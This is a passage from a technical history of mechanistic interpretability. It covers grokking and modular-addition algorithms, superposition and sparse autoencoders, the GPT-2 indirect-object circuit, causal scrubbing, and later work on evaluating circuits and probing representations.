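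The network had therefore built most of the general solution well before its test results improved. Nanda connected this to the phase change in language models, because with plenty of data, training and test loss on the same kind of task improve abruptly together. But the measures depend on already knowing the final algorithm, and the team had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

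Weight decay may not explain every case of grokking. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example. One proposed explanation is that training instabilities can have a similar effect. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though it was weaker there and the set-up was slightly non-standard.

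Nanda later judged the project valuable mainly as a proof of concept that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also thought people often overrated it and took too much interest in the particular algorithm and the explanation of grokking. Although the task was clean and the network tiny, the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

### Other ways to add

Similar networks don't always learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and found an alternative, the Pizza, in networks that added mod 59. The Clock uses attention to multiply values. When they held the attention pattern constant, the network instead averaged the positions of a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so the network can compute the answer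 from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

This fails when a and b are on opposite sides, because the midpoint then falls at the centre and has no direction. The Pizza's logits therefore include a factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero for such pairs. When the researchers isolated single circles in one of these networks, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A wrong formula can evidently fit quite well, so the ablations are an important part of the evidence for Nanda's account. The network compensated for the Pizza's weak logits for these pairs by running several copies at different frequencies. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

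*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. In this account, a neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 19, 27 and 35 at frequency 14. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such group, and combining several frequencies singles out the right number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders identify it. For instance, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

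McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Whether two networks have learned "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The Clock and the Pizza still combine a and b differently, and predicting a network's errors would require knowing which one it used.

### Two features in one dimension

The addition network was manageable partly because most of its neurons handled one frequency each. In September, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined the harder case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The team produced superposition in networks trained on features they had defined themselves, so they knew what the features were.

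The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a constant the network learns for each output. Training minimises the squared error, giving more weight to features the researchers chose to treat as more important. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i.

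With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network represented more features as they became sparser, using overlapping directions.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂:

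| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

The network recovers either feature exactly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the negative value that would otherwise appear in the other output. When both are active at equal strength, they cancel out and the network recovers neither. At unequal strengths, the weaker one disappears and the stronger one shrinks.

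Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose they are equally important and each is active with probability p. Superposition then has an average squared error of p²/3. The alternative, W = (1, 0), reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average value of the second, for an error of p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always active, the alternative has a quarter of superposition's error, but if p is 0.05, superposition has about one nineteenth of the alternative's.

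The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, where the better choice switches abruptly from one set of weights to the other. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of jump in their own calculations and in trained networks when they varied sparsity and importance, and called it a phase change. A feature could be ignored, stored in superposition or given its own dimension.

Larger toy models arranged their features in regular shapes. The team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

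Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. Two features that point in opposite directions, as in the example above, get half a dimension each. Other values clustered at 2/3 (three features in a triangle), 3/4 (four in a tetrahedron) and 2/5 (five in a pentagon). Similar shapes solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. In the network, interference between features acts like this repulsion.

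The result supported what Olah's team had suspected in 2020, that superposition causes polysemantic neurons, since there are more feature directions than neurons and they cannot each line up with a separate one. But Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to their toy model, and that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Real features differ in importance and often occur together, and both distort the shapes.

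### From toy models to sparse autoencoders

Other groups soon developed the idea. In October, Adam Scherlis and colleagues treated a layer's dimensions as a limited resource, which they called capacity, to be divided among features. In their toy model, the best allocation gave the most important features a full dimension each and the least important none, while those in between shared dimensions.

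At Conjecture, Black, Sharkey and colleagues questioned whether directions were the right unit for describing networks and proposed using polytopes. A network with ReLU neurons divides its activation space into these flat-sided regions and computes a single linear function (plus a constant) within each one. This polytope lens captures non-linear behaviour that directions leave out, but a large network has so many regions that the description also needs a way of grouping them.

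In December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, also at Conjecture, returned to directions and tried to recover them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to reconstruct the activations h of the first:

h ≈ Dz, minimising ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are candidate feature directions, which usually outnumber the neurons. The vector z shows how strongly each is present. The second term penalises the total size of z's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. On artificial data with known features, this simple method recovered the true ones. The results on a small language model were preliminary.

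Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's main tools. In 2023 Anthropic applied them to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused its analysis on a set of 4,096 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters and produced millions of features. Many were much easier to interpret than single neurons, and some influenced the model's behaviour when researchers intervened on them.

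The survey also describes persistent problems. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. A feature for words that start with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. This problem, called absorption, makes features unreliable detectors. Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points often produces sets that share less than half their features. If the features were simply there to be found, both runs should find mostly the same ones. But the runs are not mathematically guaranteed to agree, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations when the directions overlap heavily.

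Practical results have disappointed some former supporters of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave work on autoencoders a lower priority. Barez and colleagues suggest using supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, and autoencoders mainly for exploration. They add that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on other tasks.

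Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seemed in 2022, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their successes don't prove that it occurs.

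Some researchers have returned to SoLU's approach of changing the model to make it easier to interpret. For example, they train networks whose weights are mostly zero, or fine-tune a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the feature directions nearly at right angles. The second method makes the features much easier to recover reliably, but the resulting explanation applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

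## October to December: a circuit in GPT-2, a test for explanations, and new researchers

Unlike the addition network, which had only one task to learn, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how it handles one small feature of English. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from input to output. A month later their employer, Redwood Research, published a general test for explanations of this kind.

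### Mary and John

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The team called the task indirect object identification, because the answer is the person who receives something. They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

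The team worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible, using a new technique called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through everything downstream, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only influences another head. Path patching replaces the output only along chosen routes. To test whether a head affects the logits directly, the researchers ran the model on the Mary and John sentence and substituted the head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that affect those heads' queries, and continued back towards the input.

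The circuit they found carries out the simple rule in three stages:

1. Duplicate detection. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get there by another route. With help from previous-token heads, they attend to "went", the word after the first "John".
2. Inhibition. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it into the name movers' queries, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
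3. Name moving. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, five of which are described above. The sixth class has two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to and may keep the model from being overconfident. The seventh has eight backup heads, which the team discovered by accident.

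Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. They calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs from sentences that changed the position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than its identity. This is an unusual function for induction heads, and the team did not work out how they perform it.

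The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### How complete is the circuit?

To run the circuit by itself, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three different names. An average over the Mary and John sentences would have retained the information that one name was repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, 3.10 out of 3.56.

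They then removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team guessed that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Backup behavior makes ablation harder to interpret, since removing a component can change what the others do.

A circuit can therefore perform well while omitting parts the model uses. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, the results should stay close whichever heads are removed. They stayed close when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search that picked heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the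 original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score when nothing else was removed. But it did much worse than the larger circuit when the team removed random sets of components, so a good match on the original task is not enough to validate a circuit.

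The team also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a middle sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", that repeats the right name before John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

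Räuker, Casper and colleagues (2022) had asked for this kind of practical test in July. Their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, urged researchers to show that interpretability tools could help engineers, for example by diagnosing faults or finding inputs that break a model. The new sentences are a modest example, and Wang's team acknowledged that someone could have found them without the circuit.

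They also reveal a problem with the explanation. The simple rule leaves no name to output when both names appear twice, yet GPT-2 usually still chooses "Mary". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a logit difference of 2.1 on similar sentences, equivalent to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" if "Mary" and "John" were the only options. The isolated circuit scored higher, at 2.7, but this was an artefact of the test. Averaging the other paths left the second "John" as the only name that could feed the duplicate-detecting heads, so the circuit always suppressed "John".

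### Causal scrubbing

Researchers had mostly devised a separate check for each explanation. In December, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a single procedure that could test and score a wide range of explanations.

Researchers must first state the explanation exactly. They draw the model as a graph of components, and the explanation as a simpler graph whose nodes are quantities a person can understand. They then match each node in the simpler graph to a component of the model. Any component without a match should be irrelevant to the behaviour.

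Redwood's example is a model that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and component B does the same for the second. Component D is true if either check succeeds. The third number and component C don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should safely replace its activation on (5, 6, 7), since both inputs start with a number greater than 3.

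The algorithm makes many such replacements at once, working back from the output. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true:

1. For D, the algorithm draws a random input that also makes D true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A's check succeeds and B's fails. For A, the algorithm draws another input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, it draws one whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 6). C can use any input.
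3. A should depend only on the first number, so the algorithm keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from a random input. For B, it keeps only the 2.

D now receives activations computed from several unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well on average as before. Redwood's score is 100% if the loss stays at its normal level and 0% if it rises to the level produced by randomly shuffling the correct answers.

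Wang's team had replaced the outputs of heads with averages, and other studies had set activations to zero. Redwood preferred to substitute activations from other real inputs, because calling a component irrelevant means that its activations carry no useful information about the current input, not that the model would work without it. An average can also be a value the model never produces. If an activation is always 1 or −1, its average may be 0, and later layers could respond to that unpredictably. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input.

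The first test case was a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Redwood had concluded that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and close brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Hypotheses that specified how only one of these checks worked recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, while a hypothesis that specified both recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. The explanation was roughly right but either missed some routes through the model or misidentified some features.

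The simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model did worse, recovering only 35%. In this account, a head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed. Redwood raised the figure to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens, more first-layer information could reach their queries and values, and three first-layer heads were treated separately. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of what made that mechanism useful on ordinary text.

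Redwood also tried the test on the Mary and John circuit. With the MLP layers unrestricted, the scrubbed model kept about 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original study. A version that preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads kept 22%. Results varied widely from sentence to sentence in both versions.

### Is the bar too high?

Redwood Research listed several limits of causal scrubbing. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that match exactly on the relevant quantity, so it handles continuous quantities badly. It needs suitable inputs in the dataset, and it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together. It can also pass a bad explanation. For example, leaving out the negative name movers could make the rest of the circuit seem to explain more than it does. To catch such cases, Redwood suggested letting an opponent add details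 to a hypothesis until its score fell. The algorithm can be slow, because in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

In a comment on the post, Nanda called causal scrubbing a cool idea but worried that it might be too strict a test for a genuine circuit to pass. Redwood had no clear answer. A few months later, a member of the team admitted they were unsure what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could mean that it was missing minor factors or was useless for safety work.

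Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on both Redwood studies, later wrote in a review of the post that its negative results were its main contribution and had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and advised researchers to judge their methods by practical results instead. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. That result is consistent with Shlegeris's claim, because the addition network is a toy model.

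Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues had used a similar method called interchange interventions, which copies activations between inputs and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Causal scrubbing instead checks that performance stays intact under the swaps the explanation permits. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) developed the interchange approach into a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a network.

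### Testing circuits in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check explanations. They also report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion using statistical tests of six published circuits. Circuits that researchers built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those found in trained transformers matched it to varying degrees.

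The Mary and John task is now one of four in a shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which scores each circuit-finding method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. One measure rewards performance on the task. The other penalises any difference from the full model, even when the circuit outperforms it, as the isolated circuit did when both names appeared twice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

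Average scores can still hide large failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the 2022 circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding back heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, with almost no loss elsewhere. The original circuit had thus left out much of what produces the model's mistakes, and an engineer looking for faults would most want to know about that part.

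The backup heads cause problems for automatic methods that score components one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, because the backups compensate when the name movers fail. Holding other heads at their normal values in some of the tests reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. The researchers also measure how much removing a circuit harms performance on its own task and on others, since a circuit that supports every task explains little about any one behaviour.

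In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned the usual faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic methods. Depending on the method, in 13–24% of pairs the circuit with the higher score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. One reason is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may then score higher because it works well on those artificial inputs.

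A high score doesn't make a circuit unique, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different but seemed to perform the same computation, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers six kinds of evaluation, one of which checks whether repeated searches find the same circuit.

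### Reading representations directly

Other studies in late 2022 looked for information in a network's activations without tracing a circuit. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on sequences of legal moves in Othello. Small classifiers could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and editing the activations to change that state changed the moves the model predicted, which showed that the model used the information. Thomas McGrath and colleagues tracked when human chess concepts became readable from AlphaZero's activations during training. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks, without using labels, for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Later work showed that a direction can meet this condition even if it is unrelated to truth.

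### New researchers and tools

Before interpretability, Redwood worked on adversarial training. It trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which someone gets hurt, using examples that people had designed to fool the classifier. Redwood left interpretability in 2023 for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm.

In October 2022, Redwood Research announced REMIX, a month-long programme intended to expand the field quickly. A larger group would study model behaviours in parallel and test their explanations with causal scrubbing. The plan relied on this shared test because experienced researchers would otherwise have had to judge every new explanation individually. REMIX first ran that winter.

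Better software also made it easier to start doing this research. Wang's team published its experiments in a version of EasyTransformer, a library Nanda had created and later renamed TransformerLens. It loads models such as GPT-2 and lets researchers save or overwrite internal activations during a run, so a patching experiment takes only a few lines of code.

In December 2022 Nanda published the glossary that explains the Eiffel Tower example, a guide to getting started and a list of 200 open problems, many of them small enough for a beginner. He was still writing material for newcomers when he appeared on AXRP in early 2023. In 2024 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cited his posts among the field's most accessible introductions.
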